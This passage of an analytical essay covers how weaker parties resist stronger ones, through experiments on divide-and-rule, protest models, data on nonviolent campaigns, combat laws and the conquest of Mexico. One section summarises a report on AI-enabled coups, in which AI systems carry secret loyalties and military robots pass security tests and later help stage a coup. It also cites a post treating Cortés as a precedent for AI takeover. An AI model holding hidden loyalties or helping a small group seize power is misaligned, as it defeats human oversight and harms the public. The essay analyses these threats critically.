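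A would gain 5 from a successful joint challenge and B would lose 2, so both would be better off if A paid B 3 to join. The rules allow no such payment, and outside the laboratory B would have to trust A to pay once the danger had passed. The leader does not need the bribe if B is self-interested, because a responder whom the leader left alone would have 8, and challenging would reduce this to 7. With a share of the spoils, B would lose 2 instead of 1 by helping the victim, but the difference matters only if B is willing to give up something to see the leader fail.

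Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), used a related model to explain how rulers such as Mobutu in the Congo survived while impoverishing their countries. In the model, the ruler threatens to tax heavily any group that proposes removing him and to give the proceeds to the group whose help the proposers need. If everyone foresees this, no group makes the proposal and the ruler never has to pay the bribe. Foreign conquerors have also exploited such divisions, as the Spanish did in Mexico.

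### Cheap talk between strangers

If B will acquiesce anyway, a promise by B to challenge should have no effect. Economists call such non-binding communication cheap talk. Cason and Mui tested this in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2006, final version 2007) with students who played for money. In the neutrally worded instructions, the leader was "Person 1" and chose an "earnings square". The computer regrouped the players at random after every round, which kept the game close to a single encounter. Responders who could communicate could signal to each other only whether they intended to challenge.

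Leaders left both responders alone 7 per cent of the time when the responders could not send messages, and between 25 and 37 per cent of the time when they could, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader chose. Cason and Mui attribute the effect to social preferences, arguing that some beneficiaries dislike what the leader has done and will give up money to defeat it, as long as the victim is likely to challenge too. When the leader divides the responders, such a beneficiary faces another coordination problem, which a message can help to solve. In a 2010 working paper, Rigdon and Smith replicated the effect of communication, and their new treatments also suggested that social preferences play a role.

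Responders wrote different messages when leaders could read them, and leaders used the messages to decide whom to take from. Given the payoffs, a leader does better to take from a responder who is willing to challenge on another's behalf and share with one who seems readier to submit. A threat deters only if the leader learns of it, but the leader can also use it to choose whom to isolate.

### Why repetition cuts both ways

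Weingast had proposed a different remedy. If the same three players meet again and again, the responders can punish each other for failing to help. In his equilibrium, both responders challenge any taking. If either one ever acquiesces, they stop helping each other and the leader takes from both from then on. Suppose that B values each round at δ times the one before. By acquiescing while A challenges, B gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. By challenging, B gets 7 now and 8 later. Challenging is better if

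6δ/(1 − δ) > 2,

which holds whenever δ is above 1/4. Even fairly impatient responders would therefore resist, and a leader who expects this takes nothing.

But the leader also remembers earlier rounds. Suppose it takes from A and shares with B, and B joins A in a successful challenge. The leader can then take from B and offer A the share. If A acquiesces, B's payoffs are 7, 1, 2, 2 and so on. If A joins B in a challenge and the leader gives up, B gets 7, 7, 8, 8 and so on. B would have had 9 in every round if it had accepted the original bribe and the leader had kept to the arrangement. No self-interested beneficiary would challenge such a leader, and one with social preferences would do so only if it thought A probably shared them.

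Beneficiaries' reason to resist depends on what leaders do after a responder submits. In Cason and Mui's repeated games, leaders seldom took from both responders. Nearly half of their attempts to do so came in the first ten rounds, when responders jointly defeated 69 per cent of them. After that, more than 95 per cent of takings were from a single responder. Beneficiaries therefore had more reason to fear becoming the next victim than to fear a leader who took from everyone.

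The repeated games involved 378 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Some groups stayed together for fifty rounds and some for eight. Others continued until a roll of an eight-sided die ended the game, which took eight rounds on average. The table compares these groups with those in the earlier experiment among strangers and leaves out the first twenty rounds of each session, when players were still learning.

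| How long a group stayed together | Leader took something, no messages | Leader took something, with messages | Both resisted a division, no messages | Both resisted a division, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Eight on average, random end | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

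Repetition alone clearly reduced taking only in the fifty-round games. The drop was marginal with eight rounds and statistically indistinguishable from zero with a random end. Messages reduced taking in every row of the table, though the result for eight rounds was again marginal. Each repeated treatment had only six sessions, and results varied widely between them. With fifty rounds and messages, leaders took something 10 per cent of the time in one session and 94 per cent of the time in another.

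Most leaders who kept dividing were probably acting in their own interest. A leader earns 8 from a successful division, 0 from a failed one and 6 from restraint, so division is less profitable than restraint only when responders jointly resist more than a quarter of the time. Joint resistance exceeds that rate in only one of the eight treatment averages in the table.

Individual games show both effects of repetition. Taking persisted in some of the eight-round games. In nine of these, only the beneficiary had resisted in the first round, and in eight of those nine the leader then made that beneficiary the victim. But resistance also worked for some groups. In thirty games, a leader tried division but ended by leaving both responders alone, and a beneficiary had resisted in twenty-six of them. These counts group games by how they ended, so they cannot give the odds a beneficiary faced when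 deciding whether to resist.

Cason and Mui tested the fear of retaliation in a further treatment. They kept groups together for eight rounds but randomly swapped the two responders' labels each round, so the leader could no longer tell which one had resisted. Beneficiaries challenged 30.2 per cent of divisions, up from 12.8 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. This rise was larger than the one messages produced in games of the same length. The responders could still recognise each other because each group had only two. In a larger group, hiding identities from the leader might also hide them from potential allies.

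Private messages carry less risk than open resistance, and the beneficiary's message mattered most. In the four treatments with messages combined, the responders resisted jointly 59 per cent of the time when both had signalled that they would challenge, 19 per cent when only the beneficiary had, and 2 per cent when only the victim had. A victim's willingness to fight is unsurprising and gives no indication of whether the beneficiary will help.

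### Groups and free conversation

Many of the weaker parties that political scientists study are themselves groups, such as states and unions. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced each individual player with a group that decided together. Leaders divided their opponents as often as before, and responders resisted as often. Communication again helped. These results don't support, at least in this game, the idea that groups take a harder line than individuals, which *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* proposes for negotiations under uncertainty.

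Letting responders talk freely had a much larger effect. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that the rate of successful joint resistance was 58 per cent when responders could chat freely and 15 per cent when they could send only restricted messages. At the payoffs in the table above, a leader earns 6 from restraint. Division would earn it 6.8 on average if it expected resistance 15 per cent of the time, but only 3.4 if it expected resistance 58 per cent of the time.

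Victims started talking sooner and argued more vigorously, while beneficiaries more often proposed giving in. Chat differs from a single signal in that people can say what they like and can go back and forth until they agree. Cason and Mui found that the free wording accounted for more of the improvement than the back-and-forth did. The economists Siyu Wang and Daniel Houser later proposed that this is because ordinary language conveys both what people intend to do and how strongly they want others to follow their suggestion. An angry or pleading message may also make a beneficiary care more about the victim, but the resistance rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

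### From two responders to many

Subjects at Purdue typically earned US$25 to US$40 for about fifty rounds, so the one unit that a challenge cost was worth roughly ten cents, and a failed challenge cost no more than that. Outside the laboratory, people can lose their jobs or lives when a challenge fails, so they would probably resist less often than these students did. But real allies may have known each other for years or share a cause, advantages that students who met through a computer lacked. The experiments are better evidence about what helps resistance, such as private talk and hidden identities, than about how often people will resist.

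All these games also have only two responders, and both must act to stop the leader. This makes division unusually easy, because the leader needs to keep only one of them from joining. Suppose there were ten self-interested responders with the same costs. If all ten had to challenge the leader to stop it, it could take from nine and leave the tenth with no reason to join. If any six were enough, it could take from only five. Adding responders therefore helps the weaker side when it can succeed without some of them, as a crowd usually can. But a larger group may also find it harder to build trust, and experiments with only two responders cannot show which effect is stronger.

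The laboratory responders also know exactly what the leader can gain from each of them. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models a bystander who lacks this knowledge and must decide whether to help the first victim of an attacker who may target her next. She would join the fight if she knew that she was next, because fighting together is better for her than surrender. But if she thinks that the attacker has a special grievance against the first victim, she stays out, and the first victim surrenders rather than fight alone. She does so even though nobody has paid her to stay out, and the usual coordination problem does not arise, because she sees whether the first victim is fighting before she decides.

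Let c be the attacker's cost of attacking each victim, and suppose that its gain from a victim can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The gains from the two are independent, and everyone knows which victim the attacker values more. It attacks that one first. If the victims do not resist, the attacker goes on to the bystander whenever its gain from her is also at least c. After the first attack, the probability that she is next is

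(1 − c)/(1 + c).

In one of Che and colleagues' examples, a bystander who joins the fight expects to lose 0.6 times what she would lose by being conquered, counting the risk of defeat. She therefore joins only if she thinks her chance of being next is at least 0.6. That chance is 0.82 when c is 0.1, so she joins, and 0.43 when c is 0.4, so she can reasonably stay out.

Making aggression more costly can make it easier to divide the victims, because an attacker that accepts a high cost, including the diplomatic cost of breaking a strong norm, seems to have an unusual reason for this particular attack. In the example, the prospect of joint resistance deters every attack when c is just below 0.25. Above 0.25, it still does if the victims expect to unite. If they expect to be divided, an attacker with c just above 0.25 moves against the first with probability 0.94 and against both with probability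 0.56. The model does not determine which expectation the victims will hold.

Che and colleagues apply this to the Munich Agreement of 1938, when Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans, and to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. They show why the attacker gains by presenting an attack as exceptional, while the first victim gains by linking it to a wider campaign. A collective-defence treaty gives the bystander more to lose by staying out, but a neutrality or non-aggression pact may reassure the bystander and leave the first victim exposed. With more than two potential victims, even a defensive alliance can weaken resistance to the first attack, because a state that expects others to protect it later has less reason to defend its neighbour now.

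## Crowds against governments

An unarmed crowd would lose almost any fight with a modern army or police force. But a government depends on the people it rules to do the country's work, pay taxes, staff its offices and follow most orders without being forced, and they can stop doing any of these things. They can also try to win over the soldiers and police, who usually come from the same population. A strike or tax boycott works by punishment, because the government loses more by holding on to power. Defection by soldiers or police works by denial, because a government whose police refuse to shoot loses its means of defeating the crowd.

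*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020), gives several examples. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China because of the coronavirus, and it closed all but three checkpoints. Many white business owners in South Africa came out in support of the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and global sanctions. In Serbia in 2000, police officers ignored an order to fire on crowds who wanted President Slobodan Milošević to leave office. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin among the demonstrators, according to Harvard Magazine's profile of Chenoweth, *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

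A crowd is harder to divide than the pairs of responders in the laboratory games, because it can succeed without some of its members. But that also means no one person's presence decides the outcome, and each person has to guess how many others will come.

### Deciding whether to protest

Economists study this guess with a global game, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different estimate of the situation. In the version about regime change, θ is the government's strength, measured as the share of people who must protest to bring it down. Everyone decides at the same time whether to protest. Whether or not the government falls, protesters lose c, a number between 0 and 1. They gain 1 if it falls, so they end up with 1 − c if it falls and −c if it survives, while those who stay at home get 0.

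Suppose first that everyone knows θ exactly. A government with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody protests, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. Between these ranges, there are two equilibria, because each person does better by protesting if they expect everyone else to protest, and by staying home if they expect nobody else to. The theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur.

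Now suppose that each person has only a private estimate of θ with a small random error, and protests if the estimate is below some cutoff. The cutoff has to be the point at which a person is indifferent between protesting and staying at home. Someone whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff knows almost exactly how strong the government is, but she has no idea whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower than hers. For her, the share of people below the cutoff, who will protest, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The government falls if that share is at least θ, which has probability 1 − θ. She is indifferent when this probability equals her cost, so the threshold is

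θ* = 1 − c.

If c is 0.3, θ* is 0.7. Nearly everyone protests against a government that a turnout of 60 per cent would topple, and it falls. Almost nobody protests against one that would fall only to a turnout of 80 per cent, so it survives, although a full turnout would topple it. If harsher punishment raises c to 0.6, θ* drops to 0.4. Every government with a strength between 0.4 and 0.7 now survives, even though the number of protesters needed to remove it has not changed.

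The payoffs leave out free riding, because only protesters get the gain of 1. So the game best fits people who value taking part, or who expect the new rulers to reward those who did. The share should be read as a share of those who might consider protesting, which can be a small part of the population.

### Public signals and censorship

A private estimate gives a person information about the government but little about what other people believe. A public signal, such as an election result, a photograph of a full square or a broadcast that everyone watches, gives her both, so it affects behaviour more than its accuracy alone would justify.

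Suppose that the errors in private estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a public report about the government's strength has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The report then has a tenth of the statistical weight of a single private estimate. But with c still at 0.3, the threshold is 0.80 if the report puts the government's strength at 0.5, and 0.60 if the report puts it at 0.9. A government with a strength of 0.7 can therefore save itself by getting people to believe the second report instead of the first. If the report's standard deviation is below 0.2, there are again two equilibria for some reports, and the outcome depends on what people expect of each other.

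A government can therefore protect itself by suppressing public evidence of discontent, even if everyone privately knows about the discontent. It can also spread false evidence of its own strength. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models a government that does this. When the media are centralised, more information can help the government. Social media increase both the quantity and the reliability of information, which have opposing effects. In the model, a given percentage rise in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same rise in quantity, so roughly equal rises in both reduce the government's chances. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) adds an opposition leader who spreads counter-propaganda.

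*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about new media, that people will stay at home under nearly all conditions, however great their grievances. Its reasoning is that when everyone sees a different personalised feed, no public signal of discontent exists, so nobody can be sure that others know what they know. The conclusion seems too strong as a general claim. In the game above, when c is 0.3, people with precise private estimates can bring down any government weaker than 0.7 without any public signal. The conclusion is more plausible where protest is very costly or where people's own estimates are poor.

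A government's opponents often underestimate how many of them there are, because people who fear the consequences of dissent pretend to support the government. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. A small event can then reveal the discontent and set off an uprising that surprises even those who take part. Kuran described such revolutions as coming "now out of never".

### What happened to campaigns since 1900

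In 2006, Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism and doubted claims that unarmed movements could do better than armed ones. Maria Stephan, another political scientist, suggested testing the claims systematically. They spent several years building a database, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), from encyclopedias, case studies, news reports and other scholars' lists of revolutions. They found 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006.

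They included only "maximalist" campaigns, which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, and which had at least 1,000 participants. This excluded the American civil rights movement, which wanted reform. According to Harvard Magazine, a campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. India's independence movement counted as a partial success because the British took more than a year after its peak to leave.

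Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reported that the nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than twice as often as the violent ones. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth later extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods. The rates for the 565 campaigns that had ended were similar:

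| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that more people can join a nonviolent campaign. It requires less physical strength and training than a guerrilla war, and fewer people have moral objections to it. A larger and more varied movement can disrupt more of the economy, survive the arrest of some of its members and reach more of the people on whom the government relies. Chenoweth writes that most governments respond to mass movements with force, and that larger crowds then often come out to protest against the brutality. In the game, a crackdown makes joining riskier, but it is also a public event that may make people angrier and surer that others are angry too. In Syria in 2011, however, the government's violence did not lead to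 concessions, and the uprising became a civil war.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

Chenoweth reported in a 2013 talk that no government in the data had withstood a campaign that mobilised 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak. This is the best-known figure from the research, and activists adopted it as a target. The idea came from an earlier suggestion by the political scientist Mark Lichbach. In the United States, 3.5 per cent would be nearly 12 million people.

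Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, writes that the rule describes past campaigns and does not guarantee the outcome of future ones. The movement in Bahrain from 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine also reports a failure in Brunei. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent.

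The global game suggests a further reason for caution, which is that people turn out in large numbers against a government they already believe to be weak. A government with a strength of 0.2 would fall if a fifth of people protested, but in the game nearly everyone does. The largest crowds in the data may therefore have formed where much smaller ones would have been enough, and organisers who brought out the same numbers against a stronger government might still lose. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) makes a related objection, that the rule leaves out the circumstances that allow so many people to protest peacefully.

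### Objections to the data

Politics Outdoors also points out that the database relies on accounts of very different movements, written in different periods, languages and kinds of media. Some campaigns are probably missing. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) reproduced Chenoweth and Stephan's results on effectiveness, but argued that researchers may have overlooked cases because they looked where information was easy to find. A nonviolent movement that the police broke up early leaves few records, and one that never reached 1,000 people would not qualify even if researchers found it.

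Of the recorded nonviolent campaigns that ended, 51 per cent succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. If the list of violent campaigns is complete, researchers would have to have missed 96 failed nonviolent campaigns for every 100 of these they recorded to make the two rates equal. That seems unlikely, though missing fewer would still narrow the gap.

Coding is a harder problem, because many campaigns mix methods. About 40 per cent of the campaigns in the nonviolent group also had a violent flank, a fringe that used violence while most participants did not. Anisin (2021), in *Reinforcing Criticisms of Civil Resistance*, argues that a simple division into violent and nonviolent is misleading. He wants a separate category for unarmed violence, such as rioting, which he argues can help a campaign succeed. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of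 civil resistance*, treated his earlier criticisms as a way to understand the strengths and weaknesses of nonviolent action. Chenoweth holds that campaigns with some armed violence tend to do worse, because the violence brings harsher repression and makes it harder to present participants as innocent victims. The failure could also come first, since people may turn to violence once a peaceful campaign is failing.

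People may choose peaceful methods when a government already looks weak or unwilling to shoot, in which case those campaigns would succeed more often even if the method made no difference. Chenoweth replies that the advantage remains after allowing for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the 2011 book and disagree. They report that the book misstated some results in favour of its argument, that modest changes to the statistical models alter the findings, and that factors left out of the models could explain them. They also reject the book's use of instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate the effect of the method by using something that influences success only through the choice of method. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying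 that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they do not claim that nonviolence backfires.

Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they posted a working paper whose title calls the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong". The dispute is about whether unarmed campaigns do better than armed ones because they are unarmed. There is little doubt that unarmed movements have often defeated governments that could have beaten them in a fight, which matters more for understanding what weaker parties can do. But a success rate of 51 per cent does not mean that people considering an uprising have an even chance, because the database leaves out people who decided against one because the government was strong.

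### Why campaigns began to fail more often

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40 per cent from the 1960s until about 2010, reaching 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010 it has been below 34 per cent, and the rate for armed campaigns has fallen to 8 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns had become more common, with 96 beginning in the 2010s compared with 60 in the decade before, and Chenoweth at first suspected that their lower success rate was a statistical effect of this increase. But armed campaigns were also failing more often, even though they were becoming rarer.

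In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. The share of campaigns with violent flanks rose from about a third to more than half. Organisers also relied more on street demonstrations, which social media make easy to call at short notice, and less on general strikes. Marchers can show how many people are angry, but they withhold little that the government needs. Movements that grow quickly online may also lack an organisation that can negotiate, plan and keep people involved.

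These figures do not clearly separate the effects of the movements' mistakes from those of the governments' improvements. When a government makes protest more dangerous, the global game predicts smaller crowds, so falling turnout could result from better repression. Governments also infiltrate movements and provoke violence, which would increase the number of violent flanks. If social media had made information more reliable as well as more plentiful, Edmond's model would predict more successful uprisings in the 2010s, all else being equal. But social media also help governments spread misinformation and watch their opponents.

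By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the security forces, whose members were defecting less often. Governments had learned from cases like Serbia. They trained soldiers and police to hold firm even when they recognized people in the crowd, purged officers of doubtful loyalty and left the worst repression to outsiders. Saudi Arabia supplied troops in Bahrain, and Russia supplied them in Kazakhstan. Bahrain is a useful case because its movement did not lack participants. Foreign soldiers had no relatives in the crowd and did not depend on the protesters' goodwill afterward.

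Social distance may also matter within a country. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) finds that campaigns made up only of excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than campaigns made up only of privileged groups, although excluded groups still do better with nonviolent methods than violent ones. Soldiers from the dominant group may find it easier to fire on people they do not identify with. But excluded groups also tend to have less money and fewer allies in government, so the comparison alone cannot show that fewer defections explain the difference.

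Systematic evidence on the most recent campaigns is scarce. The newest version of the database available to researchers ends in 2019, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a version up to 2021 without a release date. The figures for "since 2010" therefore mainly describe the 2010s. Newer studies still find an advantage for nonviolence. Ilker Kalin and colleagues found that nonviolent movements also tend to win sooner, according to Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026).

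Chenoweth advises movements to look for other defectors, such as business leaders, if the security forces are unlikely to change sides. Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that even a movement with few participants can start a cascade of defections if it targets the right groups, though it would still need someone whose cooperation the government cannot do without.

### Governments that need fewer people

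A crowd protects its members partly because the police can identify and arrest only some of them. Suppose that each protester loses 0.1 in time and discomfort, and a further 0.5 in punishment if the government identifies them. If it can identify 20 per cent of protesters, the expected loss is 0.2 and the threshold in the global game is 0.8. If software lets it identify 90 per cent, the expected loss rises to 0.55 and the threshold falls to 0.45. The government must also be able to punish the people it identifies, which is easier if it can do so automatically, for example by blocking their bank accounts or travel.

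The historical evidence that surveillance reduces protest is less clear than this arithmetic. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, a study of the secret police in communist Poland, needed corrections to some of its results. The corrected results still showed an effect of surveillance on sabotage, but the effect on protest was weaker and no longer statistically significant in one model. Surveillance may create grievances as well as fear, and a secret police that relies on human officers and informers can watch only a limited number of people.

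Automated weapons and policing would affect defection more directly. Suppose a government has 20,000 police officers and needs 5,000 to hold the capital. It loses control if more than 15,000, or 75 per cent, refuse to act. If machines can do the work of 4,000 officers, the government needs only 1,000 and keeps control unless more than 95 per cent refuse. Partial automation would therefore help a government long before machines could replace its whole force. If machines could do all the work, the government would keep control even if every officer refused. In the global game, θ could then rise above 1, and protest would fail even if everyone joined.

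Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to people who want to seize power. Even dictators now need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, so someone planning a coup has to recruit people who could refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems more capable than people could replace these soldiers and civil servants and be loyal to a single leader. The report warns that the head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, including military robots that pass security tests and later help stage a coup. It concludes that a very small group, or even one person, could take power in an established democracy.

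This argument concerns future technology, and no coup of this kind has tested it. The closest evidence comes from a few cases in which governments replaced their own forces with foreign troops or mercenaries, as in Bahrain. Foreign troops have their own commanders and interests, whereas a machine might have neither, so full automation could make a leader less dependent on other people than in any of these cases. But machines also need engineers, spare parts, electricity and communications, and the people who provide these could refuse to work or sabotage the equipment. Designers could also build military systems to reject illegal orders, which would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse, but only if the leader could not remove the restriction.

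A population facing an automated army could still withhold its labour and taxes. How much this would hurt the government depends on how much of the economy still needs people. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated industry could wait out a general strike, like the employer whose machines can already do most of the work.

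## Wars between technologically unequal sides

An invader that wants land rather than labour has little to fear from a strike, and may leave its opponents only the choice to submit or fight. If they fight, the outcome depends partly on how far the invader's better weapons make up for its smaller numbers, and on whether the weaker armies fight together or separately.

### Numbers against quality

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple models of battle. One of them, the linear law, describes the hand-to-hand fighting of earlier times. In such fighting, Lanchester wrote, one man usually faced one man, however many others stood behind them. Two equally good armies therefore lose men at about the same rate, and an army of 1,000 gains nothing by fighting an equal enemy one half at a time. Each side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied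 by their effectiveness, so a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters ten times as effective to match the enemy.

Guns change the calculation because many people can fire at the same target. Let B and R be the numbers on the two sides, and let b and r be the number of enemies that each of their fighters puts out of action in a unit of time. Losses then follow

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay 2005) shows that under Lanchester's square law, bB² − rR² stays constant throughout a fight, where B and R are the sizes of the two forces and b and r are the effectiveness of each side's individual fighters. If both sides fight to the end, the winner is the one with the larger product of effectiveness and number squared. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and each of its members receives a smaller share of the enemy's. A side outnumbered ten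 to one therefore needs fighters who are each a hundred times as effective to match its opponent.

Under the square law, a force gains a large advantage by fighting its opponents separately. In Lanchester's example, 1,000 men meet 500 equally good ones and destroy them while losing about 134. The remaining 866 can then beat a second force of 500 and still have about 707 men. If the two forces of 500 had fought together, the battle would have been even.

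Suppose that a stronger party faces ten armies, each the same size as its own, and that each of its soldiers is worth twenty of theirs. If the ten fight together, their strength is 10² = 100 against its 20, and they destroy it while losing about as many men as one of them began with. If it meets them one after another, each battle reduces its strength by only 1, so it beats all ten and keeps 71 per cent of its men. Even a coalition certain to lose would do far more damage by fighting together. If each of the stronger party's soldiers were worth 200 of theirs, it would lose 2.5 per cent of its men beating the ten armies in turn and 29 per cent beating them together. The bargaining example with twenty parties, in which each added the same amount to the stronger side's losses from war, therefore understates what a coalition could achieve in a square-law fight.

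Real battles fit neither law well. MacKay reports that attempts to model the tank battle of Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 produced widely varying results. One analysis of many battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of about 0.7, in which case a side outnumbered ten to one would need only a fivefold advantage. Lanchester meant his square law to describe air combat, but Horwood, MacKay and Price found that data from several air campaigns do not follow it either.

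A large force cannot always use all its fighters at once. A few technologically superior fighters surrounded by enemies will find targets easily, while most of those enemies may be unable to fire back. MacKay shows that the small force can then win at least the early stages of a battle that it would lose under the square law. Hiding also helps the weaker side. If the enemy can only fire blindly into an area, spreading the same number of people over twice the area halves their losses. But an enemy who learns to find them can destroy them one group at a time.

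### The conquest of Mexico, 1519–21

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, fewer than twenty horses and a few cannon. The Mexica, often called the Aztecs, dominated several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city joined to the shore by causeways. Cortés and his allies took the city in August 1521. Most of the figures are uncertain, because many come from Spaniards who took part. *The Aztec Empire*, a student paper by Gardiner, notes that these Spaniards presented the conquest as a just war in their writings.

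Steel swords and armour gave the Spaniards a great advantage over opponents with obsidian-edged weapons and quilted cotton armour. Their horses, crossbows and guns were few but hard to resist in open country. The historian Ross Hassig argued that the Spaniards' main military contribution was to break enemy formations, creating gaps that their far more numerous allies could exploit. The historian Camilla Townsend gives more weight to technology, including the ships that brought more men, horses and weapons during the war.

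The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had encircled and cut off from supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for some weeks in September 1519 before joining them. In November, Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. The following spring, he left to confront a rival Spanish force, which he defeated and absorbed. While he was away, his garrison massacred Mexica nobles at a festival, and the city rose against it. On the night of 30 June 1520, the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fled along a causeway. There the Mexica could use their numbers against the small force, and its better weapons could not save it. Mexica in canoes attacked the narrow column from both sides and killed several hundred Spaniards and even more Tlaxcalans.

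The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, which could have destroyed them but instead helped them build thirteen small warships. Porters carried the ships in pieces over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan, where the ships kept Mexica canoes away from the causeways and cut off the city's food. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies took part in the final assault. When the Mexica captured dozens of Spaniards in an ambush during the siege, many of the allies went home, and the attack slowed until they came back.

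Smallpox arrived with Spanish reinforcements in 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. It killed many of the city's defenders and Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, including one of the leaders of Tlaxcala. The epidemic probably helped Cortés politically too, because towns that had lost their rulers asked him to decide who should succeed them.

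Tlaxcala had chosen its side a year before the epidemic, so disease does not explain the alliance. The epidemic did not leave Tenochtitlan defenceless either, since the siege still took almost three months. Conquests elsewhere give mixed evidence on how much Europeans needed disease to win. In the same period the Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean without an epidemic, though they wanted ports, not empires. But a commenter on the AI Impacts post points out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. In Mexico the allies seem to have been indispensable, since the Spaniards had failed with a few thousand of them and won with many more. The ships and steel probably were too, because Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without taking their capital. It is harder to say whether the city would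 have survived without smallpox.

In the AI Impacts post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, uses the case as a precedent for AI takeover because a small force with moderately better technology and diplomacy conquered a much larger society.

The local states did not unite against the Spaniards largely because most of them had a more familiar enemy. In 1519 the Mexica were the stronger party in the region, and Tlaxcala had good reason to see a few hundred foreigners with remarkable weapons as useful recruits to a coalition against them. After the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, the Mexica offered Tlaxcala peace and an alliance. Some Tlaxcalan leaders, including the general Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept. But the offer had a commitment problem, because nothing would have stopped the Mexica from resuming the old war once the Spaniards were dead. Nothing bound Cortés to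 his promises either, but he had no history of breaking promises to Tlaxcala.

Other towns faced a coordination problem, because each defection made the next one safer. The Mexica usually ruled through local kings and kept few garrisons, which made it easy for a king to change sides and dangerous to end up on the losing side. In Texcoco, a leading partner in the Mexica's alliance, a prince who had lost a dispute over the throne joined Cortés.

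The alliance destroyed Tenochtitlan, as most of its members wanted. The Spaniards then no longer needed their Indigenous allies against a common enemy, while further epidemics reduced the allies' numbers and ships kept bringing more Spaniards. Tlaxcala kept some privileges for its help, but it too became subject to the Spanish crown.

### The side with less at stake

The conquest of Mexico destroyed the Aztec state. Since 1800, many stronger sides have instead given up wars they had the means to continue. The political scientist Andrew Mack explained this in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) summarises his argument as follows. A much stronger state cares less about winning a small war because its survival is not at risk, while its opponent's often is. As the war drags on, the stronger state's public, or rival members of its elite if it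 is a dictatorship, force its leaders to stop. Mack's main example was Vietnam, where the United States withdrew its troops in 1973 although North Vietnam could never have invaded the United States.

In the bargaining model, the weaker side can succeed without winning battles if it can keep the war going until the stronger side's losses exceed the little it hopes to gain.

Arreguín-Toft objects to Mack's theory that a state's strength is a poor guide to how much it cares about the outcome of a war. American leaders came to believe their credibility everywhere depended on South Vietnam, and Britain fought two small Boer republics in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India was at risk. The theory also fails to explain why some very unequal wars end in weeks and others last for years, or why stronger sides have lost more often over time.

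### Wars since 1800

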